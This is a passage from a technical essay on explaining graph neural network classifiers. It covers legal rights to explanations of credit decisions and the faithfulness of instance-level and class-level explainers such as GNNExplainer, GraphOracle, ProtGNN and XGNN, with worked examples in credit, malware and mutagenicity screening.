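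Systems already in use may stay exempt for longer. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly after the new rules begin, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. On a literal reading, a private bank that installed a credit classifier in 2026 and never redesigned it might never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. For now, the GDPR is the firmer basis for demanding one.

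### American notices, and molecules

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant who is refused credit to a statement of specific reasons, whether or not a machine made the decision. Lenders provide this statement in an adverse-action notice or on request. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires it to indicate the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal. A lender can't just tell the applicant that her score was too low. A general list of patterns that lead to refusals would presumably also fail, unless the lender identified the ones that counted in her case.

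The rights to receive reasons and to contest a decision belong to people, so they don't apply when a classifier labels a molecule "mutagenic." A chemist may still find an instance-level explanation useful for deciding which part of the molecule to change. Malware detection is similar, though the developer of a harmless program may have a good reason to ask why a security tool blocked it.

In toxicity screening, the people at risk are those who later take the drug or handle the chemical. The most dangerous mistake for them is labeling a harmful compound "non-mutagenic". They will probably never know that a classifier was involved and can't demand an explanation in time, so someone has to check the classifier for them before anyone relies on it.

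### Are the individual explanations true?

A right to know what the bank "actually applied" requires a faithful explanation. An applicant who gets a plausible but false reason may be worse off than one who gets none, because she could spend months correcting something that had not affected the decision.

This can happen even when the explainer works as intended. Suppose an applicant shares an address with a defaulter and also has circular payments, and the classifier treats either as enough for a refusal. It gives her full graph a refusal probability of 0.95. The table shows, again with invented numbers, what happens when the bank keeps only the part of the graph in the explanation, or removes that part.

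| Explanation | Refusal probability with only this part | Refusal probability without this part |
|---|---|---|
| Shared address | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Circular payments | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.20 |

GNNExplainer, the edge-mask method, searches for a small subgraph that preserves the prediction. Either reason alone preserves it almost as well as both together, with a smaller subgraph, so the method may return just one. Which one it returns could depend on the mask's starting values. If the choice is random with equal odds, two runs on the same graph will disagree half the time, and two applicants in identical situations may receive different reasons.

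Suppose the bank tells her about the address, and she proves that the link is a mistake. The bank deletes the link and runs the classifier again, and the refusal probability falls from 0.95 to 0.94. The explanation was correct in that the address alone was enough for a refusal, but it did not help her overturn the decision.

Higgins and colleagues have terms for this difference. An explanation is sufficient if the classifier makes the same prediction from the explanation alone, and necessary if the prediction changes once the explanation is gone. They want explanations to pass both tests, and compare the combined measure to an F1 score, a common way of merging two scores so that a low value on either pulls down the total. If $S$ is the share of cases that pass the first test and $N$ the share that pass the second, a measure of this type is

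$$F=\frac{2SN}{S+N}$$

For this applicant, the shared address scores $S=1$ and $N=0$, so $F=0$. The two reasons together score 1 on both tests, so $F=1$.

The combined score can mislead in the opposite case, where the classifier refuses people only when both patterns are present. Removing either pattern then gets the applicant her loan. The shared address alone now has $N=1$ but $S=0$, so $F$ is again 0, even though she only has to correct the address. Someone contesting a decision mainly needs a necessary explanation, preferably the smallest one. A counterfactual explainer looks for this kind of explanation, a minimal change to the graph that would alter the prediction. It therefore fits the Court's suggestion better than an edge mask does, although deleting edges can produce graphs unlike any in the classifier's training data.

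Other explainers would fail on the first applicant in different ways. A simple gradient method scores each part of the graph by how much changing it slightly would alter the output. Yuan and colleagues warn in their survey that these scores can hardly reflect what the inputs contribute when the output is saturated, meaning that it barely responds to any change. If two reasons are each enough for a refusal, slightly weakening either one may make almost no difference, so the method could rank both as unimportant. An applicant might then be given the address, the payments or some irrelevant detail as the main reason, depending on which explainer the bank used.

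GNNExplainer hardly beat random selection in the survey's tests, which supports this concern. But those tests are several years old and used graphs with planted shapes, so they can't provide an error rate for today's explainers on loan applications. Two banks with the same classifier and explainer could also send different reasons to identical applicants if they set the explainer's size penalties or cut-offs differently.

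An explanation can describe a different model from the one that made the decision, as a 2026 malware study by Higgins and colleagues shows. Earlier methods could identify an important block of instructions in a program but not which instructions mattered within it. A graph of every instruction is often too large to process, so the researchers first merge blocks into a smaller graph, train a classifier on such graphs and use an explainer to find the important region. They then expand that region into single instructions, train a separate classifier on the expanded graphs and explain its prediction. They report that both explanations and detection can improve at certain levels of merging. But the final explanation describes the second classifier, so if a security team blocks a program because of the first classifier's prediction, the listed instructions are not, strictly speaking, the reason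 for the block.

Higgins and colleagues also describe an earlier malware study that compared several explainers. Its researchers found that picking the highest-scoring edges often left an explanation in many disconnected pieces, so they developed another way to choose edges. They also built a tool that merges the explanations of several high-performing explainers into one. Merging may improve the average result, but it also hides disagreement between explainers. Strong disagreement would give an analyst a reason to look at the case again, although explainers can agree and all be wrong.

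The case for explaining each decision still holds despite these problems, though they weaken the case for sending people an explainer's raw output. The bank can test a proposed reason before it sends the letter. In the example, it would have seen from one extra run that removing the address link changed almost nothing, and it would have found the real answer by removing both patterns in a second run. A computer can quickly test all 190 pairs of 20 suspicious edges. Larger combinations soon become too numerous to test, so a bank might miss a larger set of reasons that matter only together.

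### What correct explanations leave out

Advocates of class-level explanations reply that even if all 400 refused applicants get a true reason that the bank has tested, the bank still doesn't know what the classifier will do with the next application. That application may contain the same link to a defaulter but also a new kind of account that changes how the classifier treats the link. A random sample of single explanations can reveal common faults, but finding rare ones may take thousands of explanations.

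Explanations given under a right to explanation are not a random sample either, because people ask for reasons when a decision goes against them. They don't ask why they were wrongly given a loan or why a security tool let a harmful program through. A company that learned about its classifier only from complaints would therefore miss wrongly favorable decisions, which are the more dangerous errors in malware detection and toxicity screening.

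Discrimination is also hard to see one case at a time. According to a recital in the AI Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk partly because of the risk that it will perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination. A bank might truthfully tell every refused applicant that she has lived at her address for less than a year, and each explanation would seem reasonable. Only a comparison across many applicants would reveal that the classifier counts short residence against one ethnic group but not another.

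In the Austrian case, the Vienna court's appointed expert thought that the customer needed the formula and the values the agency had assigned to her. To let her verify that information, he also wanted the agency to disclose the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not make these disclosures a general minimum requirement. Still, the expert had a point, because a customer can hardly tell whether a company applied a rule to her without seeing how it treated other people.

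### Contesting a decision and approving a classifier

A person contesting a decision needs facts from her own graph and evidence that changing them would change the result. A good instance-level explanation can provide both, and she doesn't need to know how the classifier behaves on other people's applications. A developer deciding whether to release the classifier needs claims about graphs that nobody has seen yet. Class patterns are claims of this kind, though the developer still has to find out whether they are true.

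The bank could also use its approved patterns to decide which refusals need attention first. If a refused application contains none of them, the refusal was based on something that nobody reviewed before release, and a loan officer should check the case before the bank sends the letter. In the invented example, the officer would check 80 of the 400 refusals.

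## The case for classifiers that carry their own class patterns

The applicant and the developer need different explanations because neither can see how the classifier decides. If the bank refused loans under three written rules, the developer could see how the bank treats all applicants, and the applicant could see which rule had counted against her. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that people should build readable models like this wherever a decision can do serious harm, instead of building black boxes and explaining them afterwards. She defines a black box as a model that is secret or too complicated for anyone to follow.

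Rudin's central point is that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched everything the black box computes would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell when it is wrong can't rely on it in any case. Even near-perfect agreement would not be enough, because the explanation could still use different features from the model. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's predictions, found that race mattered in the simple model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

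Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes are more accurate, which is the usual defence of them. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and readable models helped her team find mistakes in the data. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs.

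Only part of this argument carries over to graphs. Rudin's evidence comes mostly from data with meaningful columns, such as a person's age. A table of atoms and bonds has no column for "nitro group on a ring", so the network has to learn such features. Her claim that explanations must be wrong also applies best to an explanation used in place of the whole model. A class pattern with a coverage of 48% is incomplete, but it may be accurate for the cases it covers. For complex data, Rudin suggests case-based reasoning, in which the model compares each new input with known examples. Several groups of graph researchers have tried this.

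### Comparing a graph with learned examples

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *ProtGNN*, cite Rudin when they argue for building the explanation into a graph classifier. Their classifier, also called ProtGNN, starts with ordinary message passing and pooling, which turn a molecule into one vector $h$. It then compares $h$ with a fixed number of prototypes for each class. A prototype is a learned vector $p_k$ that stands for a typical pattern in the class, and the comparison gives a similarity score:

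$$\mathrm{sim}(p_k,h)=\log\frac{\lVert p_k-h\rVert^2+1}{\lVert p_k-h\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon$ at 0.0001, the score is about 9.2 when the two vectors are identical, 0.7 when they are 1 apart, and 0.1 when they are 3 apart. A final layer turns the scores into class probabilities. Training pulls each graph towards a prototype of its own class and away from the prototypes of other classes. It also penalises prototypes of the same class that become too similar.

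A chemist can't read a vector, so every few rounds of training the program replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest subgraph in a training graph of the same class. It finds that subgraph with a tree search that removes atoms step by step. Each prototype then corresponds to a piece of a real molecule.

Seo, Kim and Park (2023), in *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck*, object that ProtGNN compares the prototypes with a summary of the whole molecule. In their example, its prototypes contain mostly carbon rings, which are common across molecules, and leave out the nitro group. Their classifier, PGIB, first selects a key subgraph in each input. To do this, it learns a probability of keeping each atom and replaces the information from the atoms it drops with noise. It then compares the subgraph with the prototypes. PGIB also merges prototypes that have become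 similar, so that people have fewer to read.

Both teams judged their prototypes by how well they explain single predictions. Liu and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether a prototype holds for a whole class. Their classifier, GraphOracle, is meant to explain classes from the start.

### How GraphOracle classifies a molecule

GraphOracle collects its candidate patterns before training. From each batch of training graphs, it takes the $K$ nodes with the most neighbours and starts a random walk of length 9 or 10 at each. The nodes on each walk and the edges between them form one subgraph. On MUTAG, this produces 100 subgraphs. Random walks take much less computation than ProtGNN's tree search, and GraphOracle ran at least twice as fast as the other class-level methods that Liu and colleagues timed.

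The walks also limit which patterns can get onto the classifier's list. With the best setting for MUTAG, about 150 training molecules form a single batch with some 2,700 atoms, and only 100 of these atoms serve as starting points. A rare fragment gets onto the list only if a walk starts near it, so a reviewer could approve a list that omits the rare faults they are looking for.

Next, one network with two message-passing layers turns every molecule $G$ and every subgraph $S_j$ into a vector, $z_G$ or $z_{S_j}$. GraphOracle compares them with a radial basis function (RBF), which falls from 1 towards 0 as two vectors move apart:

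$$s_j=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_G-z_{S_j}\rVert^2}{2\theta^2}\right)$$

Liu and colleagues set $\theta$ to 1, so the similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. Each molecule in MUTAG becomes a list of 100 similarities, and the rest of the classifier receives only this list.

That list $s$ then passes through fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The standard version has two:

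$$u=\sigma(W^{1}s+b^{1}),\qquad y=W^{2}u+b^{2}$$

The scores in $y$ become class probabilities. The last table of weights, $W^2$, has one row for each class and one column for each subgraph. After training, Liu and colleagues sort the subgraphs by their weights in the "mutagenic" row, and the ones at the top are the class-level explanation of that class.

Training aims to classify the molecules correctly and to make each subgraph belong clearly to one class. For the second goal, GraphOracle classifies each subgraph as if it were a molecule, and training adds a penalty equal to the entropy of the predicted class probabilities. Probabilities of 50% and 50% give a penalty of 0.69, while 95% and 5% give only 0.20. The first goal has a weight $\lambda$ between 0.85 and 0.99, and the penalty has weight $1-\lambda$. When Liu and colleagues trained GraphOracle without the penalty, its explanations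 scored lower.

### What happened when the top patterns were masked

Liu and colleagues compared GraphOracle with ProtGNN and PGIB on six datasets, with five runs on each. The datasets were MUTAG, Mutagenicity, BA-2Motifs, BACE (1,513 molecules that may block a human enzyme), BA-LRP (20,000 artificial graphs grown in two ways) and HIN (1,760 graphs of face-to-face contacts between hospital staff and patients).

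For each classifier, they selected the subgraphs or prototypes whose weights differ most between the classes. They used the probability of the correct class to compute Fidelity+, which masks the matching similarities, and Fidelity−, which keeps only those similarities. The gap between the two scores should be large. The table gives this gap in percentage points with half of all the patterns selected (a sparsity of 0.50), and each classifier's test accuracy in percent. GIN is a widely used message-passing network without built-in explanations.

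| Dataset | Gap, GraphOracle | Gap, ProtGNN | Gap, PGIB | Accuracy, GraphOracle | Accuracy, ProtGNN | Accuracy, PGIB | Accuracy, GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 32.74 | 0.50 | −21.87 | 91.00 | 78.00 | 75.00 | 88.00 |
| Mutagenicity | 20.91 | −0.07 | −10.17 | 76.14 | 80.37 | 74.99 | 81.93 |
| BACE | 26.21 | 4.28 | 3.88 | 83.42 | 79.61 | 65.39 | 83.42 |
| BA-2Motifs | 26.47 | −4.60 | −1.29 | 100.00 | 99.60 | 54.00 | 99.80 |
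| BA-LRP | 29.64 | 0.01 | −44.03 | 100.00 | 99.80 | 80.34 | 100.00 |
| HIN | 26.71 | −0.23 | −31.13 | 88.18 | 86.14 | 86.36 | 86.25 |

GraphOracle's own scores on MUTAG are impressive. Masking the top quarter of its patterns caused a drop of 32.38 points, while masking the other three quarters caused a drop of only 0.18. Liu and colleagues didn't mask patterns at random for comparison, but masking the low-ranked patterns provides much the same check. The ranking clearly separates similarities that matter to the prediction from those that don't.

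Keeping a quarter of 100 subgraphs still leaves 25 to read, however, and Rudin cites a limit of seven, plus or minus two, on how many things a person can keep in mind at once. Perhaps ten subgraphs would do nearly as well as 25, but the experiment did not test fewer than a quarter. On BA-2Motifs even a quarter was too few, since keeping only those patterns lowered the probability of the correct class by 5.67 points.

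The comparison with ProtGNN and PGIB is harder to interpret. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, warn that scores based on a classifier's output are unreliable for comparing different classifiers, because the classifiers' outputs have different scales. For example, the probability of the correct class can drop further in a classifier that usually gives it 0.99 than in one that usually gives it 0.70.

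ProtGNN's low scores may also reflect redundant prototypes, which would be a less serious flaw than irrelevant ones. On Mutagenicity, masking either the top half or the bottom half of its prototypes changed almost nothing. But ProtGNN is designed to predict from its prototype similarities alone, so at least some of them must affect the prediction. The prototypes probably duplicate one another, so either half is enough. Someone checking the classifier still can't tell from such a list what would change its prediction.

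PGIB's negative scores seem to come from its design. Its last layers receive the input's key subgraph as well as the prototype similarities, and Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores to this direct route. On MUTAG, PGIB lost about 21.5 points whether half or a quarter of the prototypes were kept. Because the loss was about the same in both cases, it probably came from losing the key subgraph. On BA-2Motifs, PGIB's accuracy was only 54%, barely better than guessing, so even a faithful explanation of the classifier can't reveal much.

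Liu and colleagues seem to have tested the two competing models fairly, at least on MUTAG. *Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer* (2026), by another group, reports 77.6% for ProtGNN and 76.6% for PGIB on that dataset, close to the figures in the table. But results can depend heavily on the set-up. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) reports 51% for ProtGNN on its version of BA-2Motifs, while Liu and colleagues got 99.6% on theirs.

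### The price in accuracy

GraphOracle was more accurate than GIN or tied with it at 100% on four of the six datasets, and the two had the same average on BACE. The three-point lead on MUTAG means little, because the test set has only about 19 molecules and the difference is less than one molecule per run.

Mutagenicity is a better test because it has about 434 test molecules. GraphOracle got 76.14% of them right and GIN 81.93%, a difference of about 25 molecules. Rudin would be right to answer that a loss on one dataset doesn't prove a general trade-off, and ProtGNN lost less than two percentage points on the same data. Still, a team that screens chemicals with GraphOracle would have to accept about 25 more mistakes in every 434 predictions to get patterns it can read. It is unknown whether people reading the patterns would prevent more mistakes than that. Liu and colleagues themselves call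 the balance between explanation and accuracy an open problem.

The published table of Fidelity+ scores also contains a mistake. GraphOracle's rows for BA-LRP and HIN appear to be identical, starting at 27.13 for a sparsity of 0.50. That value fits HIN, where subtracting the Fidelity− of 0.42 gives the published gap of 26.71. For BA-LRP, the published gap of 29.64 and Fidelity− of −0.39 imply a Fidelity+ of 29.25. Someone probably copied the HIN row into the BA-LRP row. The same paper lists 17.93 edges per molecule for MUTAG, but that is the number of atoms. Neither error affects the main result, but anyone who wants to use these numbers should rerun the public code.

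### Resembling a pattern and containing it

The masking test deletes numbers inside the classifier and leaves the molecule unchanged. So it shows that the computed similarity to subgraph 7, for example, affects the prediction, but not that the classifier responds to subgraph 7 when it occurs in a molecule.

The difference matters because GraphOracle compares the subgraph with the whole molecule, whose vector is the sum of its atoms' vectors. An 18-atom molecule may contain a four-atom fragment and still have a vector far from the fragment's, since the other 14 atoms also contribute to the sum. Another molecule's vector may be close to the fragment's even though the molecule doesn't contain it. Seo and colleagues raised this kind of objection to ProtGNN, and it also applies to GraphOracle. When GraphOracle ranks the nitro group first for "mutagenic" on MUTAG, a chemist will naturally read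 this as "molecules with a nitro group are mutagenic". The score behind the ranking doesn't support that reading, and it couldn't on MUTAG, because every molecule there has a nitro group.

Christiansen and colleagues had already described this problem for classifiers with prototypes. The explanation is guaranteed to be faithful to the prototypes because the prediction comes from them, but translating the prototypes into nodes and edges is usually inexact, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the resulting subgraph. They tested three designs, including ProtGNN, by comparing the subgraphs each one highlighted with random subgraphs of the same size. On MUTAG, ProtGNN's explanations got a perfect 0.00 on a measure of how far its predicted probabilities change when it is given only the explanation, but random subgraphs also scored 0.00. One version of another design, PIGNN, classified every graph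 in BA-2Motifs correctly, but removing the subgraph it highlighted changed whether the prediction was right in only 1% of cases, compared with 50% for a random subgraph.

Those were explanations of single graphs, and nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on GraphOracle's class patterns. It would involve finding the molecules that contain a top-ranked subgraph, cutting the subgraph out, and classifying what is left. Liu and colleagues avoid this kind of test because finding a pattern inside a graph is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. But the patterns here have at most about ten atoms, the molecules in MUTAG have about 18, and chemists routinely search much larger collections for fragments. The harder problem, as in any removal test, would be that the damaged molecules may be unlike those the classifier was trained on.

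Graph kernel networks, another type of classifier, partly avoid the problem that a graph can resemble a pattern without containing it. They learn a set of small graphs, called filters, and many versions compare each filter with the neighbourhood of every node instead of with the whole graph. Proszewska and Siddharth describe a common method of comparison, which counts the walks that the filter and the neighbourhood share. A high score then reflects structure in one place in the molecule. However, many of these networks learn filters with fractional edges, so a chemist may again face a pattern that no real molecule could contain.

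### Whose weight is it?

GraphOracle's ranking may have another weakness. Liu and colleagues treat column $j$ of $W^2$ as the weights of subgraph $j$. But $W^2$ multiplies the values in $u$, which the first layer produces by mixing all the similarities together.

A small example shows what could go wrong. Suppose there are only two subgraphs, a nitro group and a carbon chain, and a molecule has a similarity of 0.9 to the first and 0.1 to the second. Suppose the first layer has learned to swap them, so that $u=(0.1,\,0.9)$. If the last layer's weights for "mutagenic" are −1 and 2, the score is

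$$-1\times0.1+2\times0.9=1.7$$

The nitro group raised the score, but someone who matched weights to subgraphs by position would assign it −1 and the carbon chain 2, and would conclude that the classifier treats carbon chains as the sign of a mutagen. A real first layer could blend 100 similarities in far more complicated ways, and the two training goals don't require the first value in $u$ to correspond to the first subgraph.

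The masking results are some evidence that this doesn't happen on MUTAG. According to the paper's description, Liu and colleagues used the last layer's weights to choose the patterns but masked the similarities that enter the first layer. If the positions had been scrambled between those layers, the top quarter would be unlikely to matter so much and the rest so little. If their program masks the values in $u$ instead, we can't infer anything about the subgraphs from these results. Checking the public code could settle which values it masks.

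A single-layer version would avoid the problem, because its weights would apply directly to the similarities, as they do in ProtGNN. Liu and colleagues tried one to five layers and found that two gave the largest fidelity gap on five of the six datasets. They don't report how accurate the single-layer version was. A checker might reasonably accept a somewhat smaller gap in exchange for weights that show directly how each similarity affects the prediction.

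Even then, only the last step would be readable, because the message-passing layers that produce the vectors are as opaque in GraphOracle as in any other graph classifier. Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones, and GraphOracle is much closer to the lightly constrained end than a list of three rules is.

### Built-in explanations that explain nothing

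Many self-explainable graph classifiers instead use one part, the extractor, to select a subgraph of the input and another part to predict the class from that subgraph alone. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) proves that this design doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, even though the second part receives nothing else.

Their proof covers classifiers trained to favor small explanations by penalizing either the explanation's size or how much of the input gets through (an information bottleneck). It assumes that the classifier is always correct and that the extractor fully keeps or fully drops each edge. Under these conditions, training reaches its optimum exactly when every explanation is the smallest subgraph that produces the same prediction by itself. Azzolin and colleagues call this a trivial explanation and show that for some tasks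 it has zero faithfulness.

The task in their proof is to decide whether a graph has at least one edge. Any one of nitrobenzene's nine bonds is a trivial explanation. It is sufficient, because a graph with just that bond still has an edge. But it isn't necessary, because the other eight bonds keep the prediction the same if it is deleted. Azzolin and colleagues score faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, so the score is zero here, as it was for the applicant whose bank named only one of two separate grounds for refusal.

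This result shows that such tasks exist, but not that self-explainable classifiers usually score zero. The single bond is also a true reason, though not the only one. Azzolin and colleagues also prove that if a graph belongs to a class because it contains a certain motif, the trivial explanation guarantees the prediction whatever else the graph contains. Much of the work on chemical groups assumes a task of this kind.

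Another of their theorems is more worrying for class-level explanations. Suppose one classifier accepts any graph with at least one edge, and another accepts only graphs in which every node has an edge. Whenever both accept a graph, their trivial explanations are the same: any single edge. Someone could collect the explanations from every graph that both classifiers accept and still not know which classifier produced them. A checker who approved the pattern "an edge" would not expect the second classifier to reject a graph that has an edge but also one isolated node.

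*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse failure, in which the explanation is unrelated to the reason for the classification. In its example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, and the class depends on which colour is more common. Each graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which carry no information about the class. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes itself, then pass on the green node for one class and the violet node for the other. The second part only has to learn which colour stands for which class. The classifier is then always right, but its explanations leave out the red and blue nodes that determine the class.

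The theorem requires an extractor that makes clean choices and labels that follow a fixed rule. In its basic form it also requires nodes that appear in every graph, and it covers only five designs. But Azzolin and colleagues report that such explanations can arise in ordinary training as well as through deliberate manipulation. They also tested whether existing faithfulness scores would reject explanations known to be unrelated to the prediction. On MUTAG, the usual Fidelity+ score rejected only 4% or 5% of them. A score that replaces the rest of the graph with part of another graph rejected 99% on MUTAG but at most 14% on the red-and-blue graphs and on a set of sentences. Their new score, which tries many kinds of change to the rest of the graph, rejected 94% to 97% on MUTAG and about half on the red-and-blue graphs.

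None of these proofs covers ProtGNN, PGIB or GraphOracle, which either lack this extractor-and-classifier design or add prototypes to it. But GraphOracle's training might allow something similar. The network that produces the vectors is trained at the same time as the layers that use them, so it could move mutagenic molecules close to the vector of some harmless carbon chain because that makes them easy to classify. The chain would then get a large weight, and masking its similarity would hurt the prediction, as if the chain were a real reason. Using the same parameters to embed the chain and the molecules limits this somewhat, but the masking test can't rule it out because it never changes a molecule.

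### Tests by other researchers

An outside test of these claims needs more than one faithfulness score. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that an explanation that does well on one score may do badly on another. A simple additional check is to give a classifier its own explanation as input and see whether it returns the same explanation. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports that existing self-explainable networks often fail this check. The failure is less alarming because the changes mostly affect unimportant edges, while the important ones stay fairly stable.

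Class patterns have had little outside testing. Proszewska and Siddharth list 19 earlier evaluations of explanations for graph networks. Only three looked at class-level explanations, and none of those compared different classifiers. Their framework, AIM, has ten measures, three of which concern class-level explanations. It deliberately leaves out sparsity, because rewarding short explanations can favor ones that omit important features. Someone checking 25 subgraphs may want a shorter list, but a shorter list could easily reflect the classifier less faithfully.

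Proszewska and Siddharth apply AIM to graph kernel networks and prototype networks, then use what they learn to design xGKN, a kernel network they report is easier to explain without losing much accuracy. AIM is therefore independent of the earlier designs it examines, but not of xGKN. GraphOracle does not seem to have been independently tested yet.

Two of AIM's measures would suit it well. They check whether changing the nodes or edges of a class pattern changes the explanations of individual graphs. If a classifier uses a nitro group to recognise mutagens, replacing one of the oxygens in the pattern should change which atoms it highlights in real molecules. If the highlighted atoms stay the same, the classifier is probably relying on something other than the nitro group it lists.

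## Does the highest-scoring generated graph show what the classifier uses?

Most graph classifiers have no built-in patterns to inspect. One way to get class patterns from them is to search for the graph that the classifier assigns to the class with the highest probability. In *XGNN*, Yuan and colleagues write this goal as

$$G^*=\underset{G}{\arg\max}\;P(f(G)=c)$$

where $G$ can be any graph, real or invented. The result is easy to confirm, because anyone can give $G^*$ to the classifier and read off the probability. But $G^*$ is one extreme input, and a person checking the classifier mostly wants to know how it handles ordinary ones.

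The idea comes from work on image classifiers, where a program starts with random pixels, keeps the network's weights fixed, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels by gradient ascent to raise the class score. Yuan and colleagues give three reasons why this doesn't carry over to graphs. The entries of an adjacency matrix are 0 or 1, so they can't be adjusted gradually. People can often make out a shape in an abstract image, but an abstract graph is hard to draw and means little. Chemical rules are either satisfied or broken, so they give no gradient to follow.

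### Building a graph one edge at a time

XGNN instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The program is a second graph neural network, called the generator. Each action adds one edge to an unfinished graph, which for molecules usually starts as a single carbon atom. The generator picks an atom in the graph and connects it either to another atom in the graph or to a new one from a list of possible elements. Starting from carbon, it could build a nitro group in three actions by adding a nitrogen and then two oxygens.

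After each action, the program calculates a reward for the new graph $G_{t+1}$:

$$R_t=\Big(p_c(G_{t+1})-\frac{1}{\ell}\Big)+\lambda_1\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(p_c(\hat G_j)-\frac{1}{\ell}\Big)+\lambda_2R_{t,r}$$

With $\ell$ classes, the first term is positive when the classifier gives class $c$ a probability above $1/\ell$. For the second term, the generator completes the graph $m$ times, and the classifier scores each finished graph $\hat G_j$. These trial completions, called rollouts, help because a useful step may not raise the probability at once. For example, adding a single nitrogen to a carbon does not yet make a nitro group. The last term is negative if the graph breaks a rule by having two edges between the same pair of nodes, too many nodes, or an atom with more bonds than its valency allows.

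Suppose the new graph has a probability of 0.70 for "mutagenic", its rollouts average 0.85, and it breaks no rule. With two classes and $\lambda_1=1$, the reward is $0.20+0.35=0.55$. Training makes an action more likely if its reward is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the reward is negative, the program also removes the new edge and continues from the previous graph. Yuan and colleagues used ten rollouts per step, and on MUTAG they set the whole reward to −1 whenever a graph broke a rule.

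### What XGNN found, and where it failed

XGNN's patterns for a classifier of cyclic and acyclic graphs looked right, with cycles only in the patterns for the cyclic class. When Yuan and colleagues limited the patterns to three nodes, the classifier gave the best "cyclic" pattern a probability of only 0.75, but they note that no other three-node graph scores higher. This is an easy test of the search, because the only connected graphs with three unlabelled nodes are a path and a triangle.

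Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, could not get similar results with XGNN. They trained their own classifier on the same data, with 100% accuracy, and spent a long time tuning XGNN's settings. XGNN never produced a graph with more than two nodes, and its patterns for "cyclic" had an average probability of 0.08 for that class. They also failed to get acceptable patterns from XGNN on two other artificial datasets. These were not exact replications, because Yuan and colleagues had not published the code needed to load their original classifier. Wang and Shen were also promoting a competing method.

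The rule about removing edges might explain part of the failure. A graph needs at least three nodes to contain a cycle. If a classifier gives the early graphs a probability of 0.08 for "cyclic", the first term of the reward is −0.42, and XGNN keeps undoing its steps unless the rollouts happen to find a cycle. A very good classifier could therefore be harder to explain than a mediocre one. But this doesn't explain why the search for "acyclic" patterns also stopped at two nodes.

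On MUTAG, chlorine appeared in XGNN's patterns for both classes. The classifier always labelled graphs that combined it with bromine and fluorine "non-mutagenic", but when Yuan and colleagues started the generator from different atoms and limited graphs to five atoms, some graphs for "mutagenic" contained chlorine. They call this a limitation of the classifier if all chlorine compounds should be non-mutagenic, but they don't argue that this is true. A simpler reading is that chlorine lowers the probability of "mutagenic" and other features raise it. A generator that starts from a chlorine atom can't remove it, so it has to add features that outweigh its effect.

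The chlorine in the "non-mutagenic" patterns may also affect the prediction less than it seems to. Wang and Shen gave 1,000 random graphs to their own MUTAG classifier, and the average probability of "non-mutagenic" was 0.93. They conclude that the classifier predicts this class unless it detects enough evidence of a mutagen. If the classifier in *XGNN* worked the same way, the generator would have received a reward for almost any atom it added. Someone could check this by replacing each chlorine in a pattern with carbon. If the probability hardly changed, the chlorine would not explain the prediction.

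### Five nitro groups

Even a perfect search can return a misleading graph. Imagine a classifier that only counts nitro groups. For a molecule with $n$ of them, it gives "mutagenic" a probability of

$$p=\mathrm{sigmoid}(2n-3)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2n-3)}}$$

Suppose real molecules in the data have at most two nitro groups, and the generator can add up to five. It will add all five, because each one raises the probability. The table also includes a similar experiment by Wang and Shen on their MUTAG classifier. They attached five groups of three atoms to each of 1,000 small random graphs, varying how many were nitro groups and making the rest from random atoms.

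| Nitro groups | Imagined classifier | Wang and Shen's classifier (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.93 |

For the imagined classifier, the generated graph correctly suggests that nitro groups count towards "mutagenic". But its coverage as a class pattern is zero, because no molecule in the data contains five nitro groups. It also doesn't show that two are enough. A different classifier might give 0.999 to a graph with five nitro groups and 0.05 to every graph with fewer. The generator would return the same graph for both classifiers, although only the first labels real molecules with two nitro groups "mutagenic".

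The unrealistic graph can still be a useful warning. The explosive TNT has three nitro groups, so if someone later used the imagined classifier to screen it, the classifier would give it a probability of 0.95. No molecule in the data could have shown whether the classifier counts nitro groups beyond the second. A generator can give this kind of warning only if it can produce graphs unlike those in the data.

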